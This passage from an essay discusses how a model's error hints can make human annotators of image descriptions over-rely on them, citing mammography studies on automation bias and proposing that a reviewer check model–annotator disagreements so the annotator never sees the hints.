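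The same thing could happen with "A red cup stands to the left of the bread" when the cup is on the left but isn't red. If the model wrongly objects to "left" and the annotator agrees, they will correctly reject the sentence, but for the wrong reason. That does no harm if the project only needs a verdict on the sentence. If the annotator is correcting the description, they will change the cup's position, which was right, and leave the wrong color in place.

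People may also search less carefully at first if they know help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image on their first pass when they expected marks afterwards. A project could guard against this by showing hints on only some descriptions and not announcing which.

Having annotators judge before they see a hint also gives the project a record of both answers. With planted errors, it can count how often hints lead annotators to catch an error they had missed and how often hints lead them to change a correct answer to a wrong one. It can also ask why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed a rating after seeing AI output gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that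 they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. An annotator who becomes more confident after seeing a hint may not have looked at the photograph again.

### Other ways to limit over-reliance

Making hints optional doesn't seem to work well. In another of Kunar's experiments, people could choose to see the boxes after their first answer, but did so on only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but also had fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

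Marking only suspicious sentences is probably better than giving every sentence a verdict. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the boxes with short messages beside the mammogram. Some groups saw a message only when the system suspected cancer, and others also saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on the remaining images. People missed more cancers overall when every image had a message, and the gap between cancers the system flagged and those it missed was wider. A green tick beside "Three lemons lie in a bowl" could likewise make an annotator more likely to miss an error in that sentence.

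Warnings have mixed results. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier work in which people relied less on the marks after hearing that the system was fallible. But in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, attempts to shape radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand made no significant difference. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that people who knew how accurate the marks were made worse decisions than people who didn't. That study used a task much like Kunar's, with 12 cancers in 200 mammograms. Telling annotators that a model catches 39% of errors may therefore not be enough to make them use its hints well.

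A project can avoid the problem by not showing hints to the annotator. Patterson and Kunar describe a breast screening arrangement in which a person and an AI system each read the mammogram, and another person decides when they disagree. For image descriptions, the annotator would judge every sentence without help, and someone else would review the sentences the annotator accepted and the model rejected.

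In the GPT-5 example, the annotator accepts 28 false sentences. If the model's misses are independent of the annotator's, it will flag about 11 of these, along with about 93 true sentences that the annotator also accepted. A reviewer who caught all 11 would raise the number of false sentences caught from 37 to 48, slightly more than the 46 possible at best with visible marks. The annotator would never see the marks, so they would not pay less attention to unmarked sentences.

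The project would also want to recheck the 47 sentences that the annotator rejected, 10 of which are true. If the reviewer saw these mixed in random order with the sentences the model objected to, without knowing which objection came from where, they would have about 150 to check, and nearly a third would be false. They would then have much more reason to keep looking for errors than the annotator who read all 1,000.
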